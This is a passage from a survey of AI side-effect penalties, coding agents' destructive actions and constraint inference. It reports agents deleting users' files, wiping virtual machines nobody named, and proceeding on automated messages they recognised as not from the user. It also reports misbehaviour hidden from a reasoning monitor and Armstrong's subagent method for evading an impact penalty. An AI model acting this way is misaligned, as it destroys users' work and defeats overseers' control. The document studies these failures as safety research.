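The gridworlds each had dozens of states and usually one possible side effect. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid is alive or dead. A dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three living neighbours, and a living cell dies if it has fewer than two or more than three. In SafeLife, an agent moves around the grid adding and removing cells, and under these rules a small disturbance can spread a long way.

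The agent earns reward for creating patterns in marked places or removing red cells. The grid also contains green patterns, which are often fragile and do not affect the reward. Wainwright and Eckersley score side effects by comparing the green cells at the end with what they would have become without the agent. The score depends on how far cells would have to move to turn one arrangement into the other.

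The first penalty applied to every cell that differed from its starting state. It reduced side effects on static grids, but it usually reduced the task reward too, and at high weights the agents never finished. It worked badly on grids with spawners, which keep producing new yellow cells at random. An agent with this penalty would destroy the spawners rather than let them change the grid.

A random score for each of SafeLife's billions of states would be too hard to learn, so Turner and colleagues built one auxiliary reward in three stages:

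1. The agent moved at random for 100,000 steps, and an autoencoder learned to compress each view of the grid into a single number. That number became the auxiliary reward.
2. Over the next million steps, a second network learned how much of this reward the agent could collect after each action.
3. The agent then trained on its task for 3.9 million steps with the AUP penalty, whose weight rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

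Nobody chose what the number should represent. The table compares AUP with the same training method without a penalty and describes the penalty on changed cells.

| Task | AUP's task reward | AUP's side effects | Penalty on changed cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, few green cells | Higher | 28% of those without a penalty | Few side effects, less reward than AUP |
| Create patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% | Fewer side effects and less reward than AUP |
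| Create patterns near spawners | 11% higher | 39% | Usually no reward |
| Remove red cells | Similar | About 75% | Fewer side effects and less reward than AUP |

AUP did best near the spawners, where the world changed by itself. On the static grids, the simpler penalty was often safer because the agent caused almost every change to a cell.

Surprisingly, the safety penalty raised the task reward. Turner and colleagues suspect that it also helped the agent learn, since AUP agents improved faster once the penalty began. They could not explain why four or eight auxiliary rewards worked worse than one. Random goals were not always good substitutes. When they replaced the autoencoder with a random formula, side effects fell by 48% near the spawners but only slightly on the other tasks.

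The results also varied with the levels. In further runs on the first task, AUP earned 98% of the unpenalised agent's reward but still caused just over half as many side effects. Turner and colleagues trained these agents on usually eight levels at a time and tested them on the same levels. Side effects tended to increase when agents trained on more levels, though AUP still caused fewer than the method without a penalty.

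### Leaving room for the next task

AUP doesn't specify which goals an agent should remain able to pursue. Krakovna and colleagues answer that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. An agent that breaks the vase today can't put flowers in it tomorrow. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) describes a similar game in which the agent acts before the human has told it the objective, so it does best by preparing for a range of plausible objectives.

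In the future-task method, each possible later task is to reach a particular state, and all states are equally likely to be the target. If the agent would need N steps to reach the target, the task is worth γᴺ, the same formula that relative reachability uses. Krakovna and colleagues give the agent a reward equal to the average of these values times a weight.

This reward alone gives the agent a reason to interfere. On the sushi belt, an agent that takes the dish before the customer eats it keeps every later task involving that dish possible. Krakovna and colleagues remove this incentive by imagining a reference agent that has done nothing since the start. The real agent earns credit for a later task only once both agents could have completed it, so its value becomes

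γ^max(N, N′)

where N′ is the number of steps the reference agent would need. The customer has eaten the reference agent's sushi, so N′ is infinite for any task that needs the dish, and saving the dish earns nothing. If γ is 0.99 and the reference agent needs three steps for some other task, the real agent gets 0.97 for being three steps away, 0.95 for being five steps away and still only 0.97 for being one step away. It can therefore never do better on this reward than by doing nothing, although the proof covers only worlds without chance events.

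In such worlds, the method creates the same incentives as relative reachability counting losses only. It therefore has the same weakness with off switches.

Krakovna and colleagues compared it with a reward for being able to return to the starting state. The table gives the average number of times per episode that an agent interfered with the sushi or caused a side effect.

| Auxiliary reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two boxes and coins | Three boxes and coins |
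|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Return to start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Too large to compute |
| Future tasks with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Too large to compute |
| Neural estimate with baseline | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Collecting a coin removes it permanently, so the agent in the second row lost its auxiliary reward as soon as it completed its task and had no further reason to be careful with the boxes. The exact future-task method avoided this problem but ran out of memory with three boxes. The neural estimate could handle three boxes, but the agent using it caused about one side effect per episode.

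### Improvements the penalty discourages

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) points out that an agent need not avoid a side effect that everyone likes. AUP makes no exception for such effects. If a robot repaired a dripping tap on its way to another job, AUP would penalize the repair because it would change what the robot could do with the tap.

A designer can add a reward for repairing taps, but only after thinking of it. Another option is to choose auxiliary goals that reflect what people value. Lindner and colleagues accept in their survey that AUP could then distinguish good changes from bad ones. But someone would have to specify those values well enough for every state, which is the problem the penalty was supposed to avoid. Lindner and colleagues also suggest treating a large penalty as a reason to ask the designer for feedback, which would help when the task and the penalty conflict.

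The survey raises a more technical objection to simulating inaction after each action. An agent considering a jump would have to simulate doing nothing in mid-air, so it could not plan its landing. The penalty could then include a fall that would never happen. Lindner and colleagues suggest simulating what the agent would actually do next.

On the podcast AXRP (2021), host Daniel Filan asked Krakovna how deliberately sending a hurricane into an important city differs from other effects on the weather, except that people care about it more. Krakovna agreed with a point she credited to Rohin Shah, that a measure of impact that ignores human values probably can't be useful.

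### Safe or useful

Shah argued more broadly that it is hard to design a penalty that doesn't depend on human values, prevents every catastrophe, and still lets the agent do useful work. A penalty of 1.01 for every action except the no-op would meet the first two conditions if no task gave a reward of more than 1, but the agent would never do anything. Shah did not claim to have proved that the three conditions are incompatible. Turner replied that it was too early to give up, since his formula was only a first attempt.

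A more substantial reply is that catastrophes destroy the ability to achieve almost any goal, whereas ordinary work does not, so there might be a penalty weight high enough to prevent catastrophes and low enough to allow ordinary work. This is plausible for making a paperclip, but less so for building a railway, which also changes what many people can do.

The experiments show how narrow the useful range of penalty weights can be. In the gridworlds, reaching the goal ended the episode and removed any chance of auxiliary reward, so an agent that earned 1 for the task received 1 − λ after the penalty. The agent never finished when λ was above 1, and it began to cause side effects when λ was too small. In SafeLife, agents with a final weight of 0.1 could work but caused many side effects, and agents with weights well above 0.5 stopped moving. Neither environment contained anything like a catastrophe,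 so these results do not settle Shah's argument.

### A helper outside the penalty

Stuart Armstrong suggested that an agent could evade the penalty by building a second agent, called a subagent. Suppose the first agent could earn 10 from each auxiliary reward. It builds a subagent that pursues the task but will not help with the auxiliary goals. The subagent can gather any amount of power. If the first agent's abilities start to change, the subagent restrains or assists it so that the first agent could still earn exactly 10 from each auxiliary reward. The first agent incurs a small penalty for building the subagent and almost none afterwards.

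Simulating the future more carefully does not solve this, because both totals would also stay at 10 in the simulation. Changing the baseline does not solve it either if the penalty still measures only the first agent's abilities. A penalty could include the subagent's abilities, but the agent would then need a reliable way to tell a subagent from an ordinary tool or a person.

Measuring what other people could still do would be a more direct remedy. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* first limits the agent to actions that satisfy a constraint based on the person affected, then has it choose among them according to its own objective. This would count the subagent's harm to that person, but it requires modeling the person's future as well as the agent's.

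### Language-model agents

AUP is difficult to use to train a language-model agent because it would need estimates of how well the agent could pursue each auxiliary goal after every possible command or email. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* keeps the form of AUP's penalty but replaces those estimates with scores from other models, and applies the penalty when the agent chooses an action instead of during training.

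Other safeguards also work at run time. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes guards that block hard-to-reverse actions, and a common interface that lets providers label their tools as read-only or destructive, though these labels are only advisory.

Some evaluations now judge changes by whether the user authorised them rather than by their size. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 frontier models on 201 office tasks and found unauthorised side effects in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the goal.

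In *RLVP* (July 2026), Li and Shi used penalties to train a language model to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which software checks each step. In one experiment, the only training signal was a penalty for steps that produced an error, with no reward for completing the proof. The success rate fell to essentially zero in all three training runs, because the easiest way to avoid errors is to attempt nothing.

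This penalty was for mistakes and did not measure changes to the surroundings, so the result does not test AUP or the future-task method. An AUP agent with no task reward should also do nothing, since only the no-op is sure to avoid a penalty. The experiment shows that a penalty cannot replace a reason to act.

Li and Shi had better results when they combined penalties with a reward for success. They trained a smaller model to carry out tasks by typing commands, and penalised destructive commands such as deleting a database. Harmful actions fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode, while productive actions rose from about 4 to about 13. The success rate was 10% with the penalty and 12% without it, a difference within the variation between runs. With so few successes, it is unclear how the penalty would affect a more capable agent. Li and Shi also chose the penalties by hand, so someone still has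 to anticipate each kind of damage.

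## AI agents working among a user's files

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits them and runs commands on a computer. Like the robot in RLSP, it usually starts work in a place that someone has already used for years. Its folder may hold finished work, half-finished edits, settings someone adjusted once, and rubbish. The user's instruction mentions very little of this.

Files carry more evidence about what people want than most objects in a room. Each file has a name, a location and a date of last change, and a version-control system such as Git may record who changed what. But an agent can also destroy large numbers of files as easily as a single file.

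### Short requests that delete a lot

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), the safety report for a model behind its coding agent Codex, warns that an agent may carry out simple requests such as "clean the folder" or "reset the branch" with commands that lose data. `rm -rf` deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. `git clean -xfd` deletes every file that Git does not track, including those the user told it to ignore, and `git reset --hard` discards edits that the user has not yet committed to the project's history. Git cannot restore the work that these last two commands remove.

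OpenAI noticed that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made while they were working. One likely reason is that an agent that finds a file different from how it left it treats the difference as an error to undo. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI added a simulated user to the reinforcement learning:

1. The agent starts work on a task.
2. While it works, the simulated user makes edits that conflict with what the agent is doing.
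3. The agent receives a positive reward if it does not revert those edits during the run.

For example, an agent might be renaming a function when the user rewrites a line the agent has just changed. The agent can work around the new line, but it loses the reward if it restores its own version.

This reward doesn't depend on why the user made the edit or how much they value it. It resembles a side-effect penalty whose baseline includes the user's edits. If the baseline were the starting state, the agent would have a reason to undo those edits, just as the agent in the sushi world had a reason to take the dish off the belt.

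The simulated user is also an easy case, because someone who changed a line a minute ago almost certainly wants the change. A file that nobody has touched for three years is harder to interpret, since the user might treasure it or have forgotten it. The training rewards agents for respecting a user's recent changes, which is different from respecting files the user has long left alone.

OpenAI used the same training for the next two Codex models, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) and *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI also added prompts to Codex's command-line version so that the agent would ask the user about conflicting edits before proceeding.

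### Scores from GPT-5-Codex to GPT-5.6

To check the training, OpenAI built a test that places a user's changes in the agent's way and scores whether the agent preserves them. The table gives the scores, out of a perfect 1, from three system cards. The later two are OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). GPT-5.6 comes in three versions, of which Sol is the most capable and Luna the cheapest.

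| Model | November 2025 | April 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | – | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | – | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | – | – |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | – | 0.76 | – |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | – | 0.88 | – |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | – | 0.86 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | – | – | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | – | 0.73 |

The first model trained with the simulated user scored only 0.05 higher than GPT-5.1-Codex. The largest jump came with GPT-5.3-Codex, when OpenAI added the cautionary prompts. The score fell when OpenAI dropped those prompts for GPT-5.6, which it had trained to work more independently and to avoid overwriting even without reminders. The models differ in other ways too, but this suggests that some of the earlier improvement came from telling the agent to be careful.

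An agent that did nothing would get a perfect score on this test, so OpenAI also reports how often a model both leaves the user's data intact and completes the task correctly. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each did this in 44% of runs, Terra in 37% and Luna in 32%. The tasks are difficult and the conflicts are deliberate, so these figures don't measure how often the models fail in everyday use.

### Undoing only its own work

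Cleanup requests are harder to carry out safely because the agent has to delete something. In its work on GPT-5.5, OpenAI tested agents on reverting their own changes after a long run in a workspace that also contained a user's changes.

| Model | User's work preserved | Perfect reversion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.53 | 0.18 |
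| GPT-5.5 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 for leaving the user's changes alone during other tasks, but when asked to clean up, it preserved the user's work in only 8% of cases. A good score on the first test is therefore a poor predictor of how an agent will handle a clean-up.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 to revert its own changes while protecting the simulated user's. Perfect reversions rose from 18% to 52%, but the share of runs that preserved the user's work rose only from 53% to 57%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from the agent reverting its own changes more accurately.

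In this test, the agent has to infer who made each change, but not whether the user still wants it. OpenAI says it wants agents to "protect user changes by default". That rule is enough when the agent only has to remove its own files, but not when the user asks for a clean folder, because most of the clutter may be the user's own.

### The deleted home folders of July 2026

About a week after OpenAI released GPT-5.6, several users reported that it had deleted their files. One of them, the technology investor Matt Shumer, said he had lost almost everything on his Mac, according to *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Accidentally Deletes User Files*. OpenAI confirmed that the model could delete local files and databases in Full Access mode, where it runs without the sandbox that normally limits what it can reach.

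The technology news site The Decoder reported OpenAI's explanation. The model tried to set up a temporary directory by changing `$HOME`, a variable that normally holds the location of the user's personal folder, and then accidentally wiped that folder. OpenAI called this "an honest mistake" that had happened in "a handful" of cases, and said it should not happen even in Full Access mode. The company was adding safeguards and changing its documentation to steer users towards safer modes.

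On this account, the model deleted the files because it lost track of which folder its command would delete, not because it judged them worthless. A better understanding of what the owner wanted would therefore not have saved them. A sandbox probably would have, since by default Codex can edit files only in the current workspace. But that kind of sandbox would not protect an old backup inside the workspace, which is where an agent works when a user asks it to tidy a folder.

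### Three virtual machines nobody named

A different mistake appears in OpenAI's records of its own staff using GPT-5.6 Sol. A user authorised the agent to delete three remote virtual machines (computers simulated in software). The agent could not find machines with those names where it looked, so it chose three others without asking. It killed the processes running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that uncommitted work on one machine might have been lost, and stopped after the user objected.

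OpenAI attributes such behaviour to eagerness to finish and to "assuming that actions are allowed unless they're explicitly and unambiguously prohibited". But people don't prohibit what hasn't occurred to them. Suppose 99% of users who would object to losing the other machines don't mention them, and neither do 99.9% of users who wouldn't object. The likelihood ratio is then 1.01, so the lack of a prohibition is almost no evidence that the deletion is acceptable.

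OpenAI estimated how common serious overreach was by replaying the start of real internal coding sessions and letting a new model continue them while another model simulated the computer's responses. It counted behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. OpenAI suspects GPT-5.6 Sol's greater persistence was partly responsible, and advises users to supervise the model on long tasks.

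OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the same kind of simulation on 54,218 tasks, which produced 73 serious flags for GPT-5.6 Sol and 34 for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. These flags cover many kinds of misconduct besides deletion. The monitor may also have missed more of Astra's misbehaviour, because it relied on each model's written reasoning and Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour. This matters less for deletion, since OpenAI's tests indicate that highly destructive actions are usually visible without the reasoning.

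### An old backup in a folder to be cleaned

Suppose a user asks an agent to clean up the folder for a website she maintains. Among the log files is a two-gigabyte file called `archive.zip`, which nobody has changed for three years. The agent needs to estimate how likely she is to mind losing it, and it starts at even odds. The probabilities below are guesses for illustration.

The age of a backup is almost no evidence of whether the user wants it, because people open backups only when something goes wrong. A backup she wants might sit untouched for three years 90% of the time, and one she does not want 95% of the time, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.95. People return to drafts they care about, so for a draft report the first figure might be 20%, and the ratio would be 0.21. Three untouched years therefore suggest that a draft is abandoned.

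The plain name is slight evidence that she doesn't want the file. If 30% of wanted backups and 10% of unwanted ones have a descriptive name, such as `before_server_move.zip`, a plain name gives a ratio of 0.70/0.90, or 0.78. The location is evidence that she does want it, because the file is in the main folder rather than one meant for temporary files. If that is true of 98% of wanted backups and 70% of unwanted ones, the ratio is 1.4. Multiplying the ratios for all three clues gives 1.03, which leaves the probability that she wants the file at 51%.

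The version history is more informative. Last spring the user removed a dozen old files from this folder but left the archive in place. If a wanted backup survives such a clean-up 95% of the time and an unwanted one 40%, the ratio is 2.4 and the probability rises to 71%. RLSP applies the same inference to a vase that stays intact in a busy room. The multiplication assumes that the clues are independent, which is only roughly true, since people who never label files may also delete them less thoroughly.

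Git does not track the archive itself, so it can't restore the file if it is deleted. The lack of tracking is weak evidence of what she wants, because people commonly leave large archives out of Git. If someone had told Git to ignore `archive.zip` by name, rather than all zip files, that would be better evidence that they expected it to stay.

The right action also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose deleting a wanted backup does the user 100 units of harm, keeping an unwanted one does 1, and having to answer a question does 0.5. If there is a 71% chance that the user wants the backup, the expected harm is 71 units from deleting it, 0.29 from leaving it and 0.5 from asking. The agent should leave it and mention it in its report. If the disk is nearly full, so that keeping an unwanted backup does 10 units of harm, the expected harm from leaving it rises to 2.9 and the agent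 should ask.

Deleting without asking is the best choice only if the probability that she wants the file is below 0.5%, and none of these clues comes close to showing that. Inference is still useful, mainly for deciding whether to leave the file alone or ask about it. The agent could also list the archive's contents, which would help the user answer if she has forgotten what the archive is.

### Inferring, preserving and asking

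The clearest evidence is about agents preserving a user's edits. OpenAI rewards agents for leaving them alone, and the scores measure whether the edits survive. An agent can earn the reward without judging which edits matter.

Some evidence also suggests that agents ask, at least when instructed to. OpenAI gives its deployed agents a confirmation policy, which lists when they must pause for the user's approval. It tested the policy in simulated workplace applications, with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking items that made mistakes likely. Without the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of cases, Terra and Luna in 2.4%, and GPT-6 Astra in none. With the policy, the rate was 0.0% for all four. These figures don't distinguish an agent that asked from one that left things alone.

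Asking too many questions is also a problem. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI built a test to detect agents that avoid work by asking for confirmation when the task is already clear. An agent that asked about every log file would protect the backup, but the user might start approving its requests without reading them.

Asking for permission protects the user only if the agent waits for the user to answer. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, put GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises where it could attack targets outside its assignment. OpenAI reports that Astra often (81%) tried to get the user's permission but sometimes (27%) went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some of these cases, its reasoning showed it had recognised the messages as automated.

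None of these results shows an agent inferring from a file's condition that somebody keeps it on purpose. A test could use two copies of the same folder, one with a history showing that the user kept a backup during an earlier clean-up and one without. An agent that preserves the backup in both copies is following a general rule, while one that deletes it or asks about it more often when the history is missing is using that history as evidence of what the user wants.

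## Inferring rules from actions people never take

An observer who can watch people act, not just see what they leave behind, can also learn from what they never do. Suppose a gardener wheels her barrow from the gate to the compost heap and always goes round the lawn, even though crossing it would be shorter. She may be obeying a hidden constraint, a rule missing from the observer's reward function for her. With inverse reinforcement learning, the observer would explain the detour by changing the reward function. With constraint inference, the observer keeps the reward function, here a preference for short trips, and looks for a ban that would explain the detour.

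An early version of the idea appears in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018). If a demonstrator passes up a more efficient path, that path must contain something unsafe. But any place along it could be the forbidden one. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rank the candidates by how well each would explain the demonstrators' behaviour.

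### The ban that removes the most probability

Scobee and Sastry start by modelling a person with no hidden constraint. This person is Boltzmann-rational about whole trajectories, so the probability of a trajectory ξ is proportional to exp(R(ξ)), where R is its total reward. A ban C makes some trajectories impossible and leaves the others in the same proportions. If the N demonstrations are independent, their probability is

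P(demonstrations | C) = Π exp(R(ξ)) ÷ Z(C)ᴺ

The product runs over the demonstrated trajectories, and Z(C) is the sum of exp(R) over every trajectory that C allows. If any demonstration breaks C, the probability is 0.

The demonstrations and their rewards are fixed, so a ban can raise this probability only by making Z(C) smaller. The best single ban therefore removes the most probable set of trajectories it can without ruling out a demonstration. If those trajectories have total probability p for an unconstrained person, each remaining trajectory becomes 1/(1 − p) times as probable. After N demonstrations, the likelihood ratio in favour of the ban is 1/(1 − p)ᴺ.

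Suppose a gardener would cross the lawn on 30% of her trips if no rule banned it. Ten trips without a crossing would then have a probability of 0.7¹⁰, or 0.028, without a ban and 1 with a ban, so the likelihood ratio in favor of a ban is about 35. If the lawn is out of her way and she would cross it on only 2% of trips, the probability without a ban is 0.82 and the ratio is 1.2, which is almost no evidence of a rule. It would then take about 177 trips without a crossing to reach a ratio of 35.

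Scobee and Sastry treat all possible bans as equally likely beforehand. If only one lawn in twenty has a rule against walking on it, a likelihood ratio of 35 raises the probability of a rule from 5% to 65%.

### When to stop adding bans

One ban may not explain everything, so the algorithm adds them one at a time:

1. For each possible ban on a state, an action or a feature, calculate what share of the model's trajectories would break it at least once.
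2. Discard any ban that a demonstration breaks, and add the remaining one with the largest share.
3. Recalculate with the new ban in place, and repeat until the next ban would improve the fit by no more than a set threshold.

Scobee and Sastry judge the fit by the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution of trajectories is from the demonstrated one. A ban that removes a share p of the predicted trajectories reduces the divergence by −ln(1 − p), which is 0.36 for the lawn. Suppose the model also predicted that the gardener would cut through a flower bed on 2% of trips, by a route that misses the lawn. With the lawn ruled out, that share rises to 2/70, or 2.9%, and banning the flower bed would reduce the divergence by only 0.03. In their main experiments, Scobee and Sastry used a threshold of 0.1, so a ban had to remove more than 9.5% of the predicted trajectories. With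 that threshold, the algorithm would stop after banning the lawn.

They chose this measure because it does not depend on the number of demonstrations, but the strength of the evidence does. At a threshold of 0.1, the algorithm adds the ban on the lawn after a single trip round it, when the likelihood ratio is only 1.4. If people who were free to cross a lawn would do so on 2% of trips, the algorithm never adds a ban, even after 1,000 trips without a crossing, which would have a probability of about two in a billion if there were no ban.

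Without a stopping rule, the algorithm would forbid every state and action that nobody used, because each extra ban raises the likelihood of the demonstrated behaviour. If a gardener made ten trips along two paths, it would ban every other path in the garden. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes another remedy, which is to subtract a penalty for the size of the set of bans.

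Scobee and Sastry tested the algorithm on a nine-by-nine board, where simulated demonstrators travelled from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right. From 100 demonstrations, it found real bans on a feature, an action and several states. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because a demonstrator heading right would rarely make that move even if it were allowed.

They also divided a floor into one-foot squares and recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on it. The algorithm correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle, but it missed some of the obstacle's squares and wrongly marked three free ones. A lower threshold might have found more of the obstacle but also banned more free squares.

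The reward function in this experiment came from people walking through the same space before the obstacle was there. This is a good way to separate a new rule from an old preference, because the earlier walks would already reflect the preference. This method can't be used when the rule is older than the observations.

The algorithm also requires demonstrators who never break the rules. If the gardener crosses the lawn once in a thousand trips, the likelihood of a ban falls to zero. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) addresses rules that people may occasionally break.

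### Robots with too many states to check

A robot whose joints can be at any angle has too many states to check one by one. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replace the list of bans with a neural network that gives each combination of state and action a score between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). They train a policy to earn the known reward while avoiding whatever the network currently forbids. They then compare the policy's trajectories with the expert's and lower the scores of combinations that appear more often in the policy's. Repeating these steps brings the two sets of trajectories closer together. An extra term in the network's training objective pushes all scores towards 1, so that the network forbids as little as possible.

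In one test, a simulated agent earned 3 points each time it drove onto a golden tile on a track. The designers wanted it to drive laps, but it could earn more by moving back and forth on one tile. The agent drove laps when it was given constraints learned from an expert that did so. In two other tests, a simulated cheetah and a four-legged "ant" learned to stay out of a region behind them, although running backwards was easier and earned the same reward.

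An imitation method that knew the same reward did equally well on these tests. The methods differed when Anwar and colleagues transferred the constraints learned from the ant to a simple point-shaped robot and to an ant with two disabled legs. Both robots matched expert performance when they used the constraints from Anwar and colleagues' method. With the imitation method's constraints, they broke no rules but earned less reward than robots that ignored the rules. Those constraints apparently forbade much of what the original ant had simply not done.

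### Learning from several tasks

A cook who is making toast stays away from the sink, and a learner that sees only this task might infer a rule against going there. Watching her wash up would correct the mistake. But she avoids breaking plates during both tasks, so the learner would keep a rule against breaking them. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) use multiple tasks in this way in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*. They train a policy for each task on its known reward and look for a single constraint that best separates these policies from the experts'.

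One experiment used an ant in a maze. The ant could pass through the walls, but each step inside one broke the hidden rule. The learner saw experts complete ten tasks with different starting points and goals. When it used data from only one task, it inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Learning a separate constraint for each task and then combining them also failed. Learning one constraint from all ten tasks together approximately recovered the true maze.

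Recovering a constraint exactly is much harder. The proof by Kim and colleagues requires as many independent expert policies as there are combinations of state and action, which is 648 for a nine-by-nine board with eight moves per square. In each task, the expert must also have been able to earn more reward by breaking the rule. Kim and colleagues therefore give a weaker guarantee that a learner that has seen enough tasks will, on average, be nearly as safe as the experts on new tasks of the same kind.

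### When the reward is unknown

All of these methods start from a known reward function. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that different combinations of rewards and constraints can produce the same demonstrations. The gardener's detour fits either a rule against crossing the lawn or a dislike of wet grass.

Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, avoid having to choose between these explanations. Their method, CoCoRL, describes each demonstrator by expected feature totals and treats any weighted average of demonstrators as safe:

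f(π) = Σ λᵢ f(πᵢ), where every λᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ λᵢ = 1

Here f(π) is the list of totals for a new policy, and the πᵢ are the demonstrators' policies. For example, if one safe driver scores 40 for speed and 30 for closeness to other cars, and another scores 60 and 10, then a policy that scores 50 and 20 is halfway between them. If each rule limits a weighted sum of the totals, this policy obeys every rule that both drivers obey. A policy that scores 60 and 30 is not between them, so CoCoRL does not allow it.

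CoCoRL thus deliberately forbids everything outside the range of the demonstrations. Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger set is certain to be safe without further assumptions. For the sake of this safety, CoCoRL ignores the likelihood ratio, so among options missing from the demonstrations, it treats one that people would often have used the same as one they would never have used.

In ten-by-ten gridworlds, CoCoRL's policies were consistently safe and approached the best safe reward as demonstrations accumulated. Lindner and colleagues also tried three methods based on inverse reinforcement learning, and none was safe, even the one given the demonstrators' rewards. In a driving simulator, the policies from these methods mostly avoided crashes but broke speed limits and drove too close to other cars when doing so increased their reward. The methods had learned penalties instead of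 bans, and a penalty large enough for one task may be too small for another.

CoCoRL needed about 200 demonstrations to drive well. When the search found no policy in the safe set, the car stopped before the junction. Kim and colleagues object that a learner restricted to mixtures of earlier behaviour may do very badly on a new task. This is a real risk, although CoCoRL did learn to drive straight ahead from demonstrations of only left and right turns.

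In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) try to learn both the rules and the preferences. Their method, MOCI, sorts unlabelled trajectories into groups, estimates each group's reward weights, and adds bans that improve the likelihood across all groups. In their main example, ten trajectories come from people who like walking on grass and ten from people who like rocks, and nobody can enter water. Neither group's preference explains why both avoid water, so a ban explains it better.

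On a five-by-five grid, the mean squared error of MOCI's constraints was 0.027, compared with 0.25 for a version of Scobee and Sastry's method and 0.36 for Anwar and colleagues' method. In a separate comparison over 50 sets of demonstrations, modelling two groups instead of one reduced the error only slightly, from 0.027 to 0.023. About 13% of the tiles that MOCI marked as forbidden were open, typically because nobody had happened to visit them. If the threshold is too low, MOCI also marks tiles that people merely dislike as forbidden.

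### Simulating what the expert passed up

Many methods find forbidden behaviour by letting a robot try it, or by using recordings of robots that may have broken the rules. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) presents CF-KKT, a method that learns the constraint from safe demonstrations alone. CF-KKT first learns to predict the effect of each action. It then takes 24 steps of a demonstration, randomly varies the actions in 64 ways, and simulates the results. If a variation would have earned more reward than the expert's actions, including the estimated value of the final state, CF-KKT treats it as forbidden. With a perfect expert and perfect predictions, this inference would always be right, because the expert would have taken any better option that the rules allowed.

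Zhang and colleagues compared CF-KKT with ICSDICE, an earlier method that also learns from recordings of possibly unsafe behavior. In four mazes, the overlap between the inferred and true forbidden areas averaged 0.707 for CF-KKT and 0.425 for ICSDICE, where 1 is a perfect match. They then used the learned constraints to train five simulated robots. The table gives the average number of steps, out of 1,000 per run, that broke the hidden rule.

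| Robot and hidden rule | ICSDICE | CF-KKT, known reward | CF-KKT, learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 87.5 | 2.8 | 7.1 |
| Ant, limit on joint speeds | 82.3 | 15.3 | 89.4 |
| Hopper, limit on foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 | 65.1 |
| Cheetah, forbidden region | 83.0 | 54.3 | 133.5 |
| Walker, speed limit | 170.1 | 74.3 | 138.0 |

With the known reward, CF-KKT reduced violations by between 35% and 97%. When Zhang and colleagues replaced that reward with a neural network's estimate, violations rose on all five tasks. Violations fell again when the network also learned to match how the true reward changes with small changes in state or action. But this training requires knowing the true reward function, so it doesn't solve the problem for an observer who has to guess what people want.

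### A rule, a taste or a habit

An observer who assumes the wrong reward function can infer a rule that does not exist. Suppose the observer thinks the gardener cares only about distance and would cross the lawn on 30% of trips if she were allowed to. In fact she is allowed to, but she dislikes wet shoes and would cross on only 2% of trips. After ten trips without a crossing, the observer calculates a likelihood ratio of 35 to 1 in favour of a ban, although she had an 82% chance of making no crossings even without one. The ten trips are good evidence against her being free to cross and caring only about distance, but they favour a ban over a dislike of wet shoes by only 1.2 to 1.

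The difference matters when a robot takes over pushing the wheelbarrow. A rule against crossing the lawn probably applies to the robot too, but a dislike of wet shoes does not. A ban is also absolute, so a robot that mistook the dislike for a ban would go round the lawn even in an emergency.

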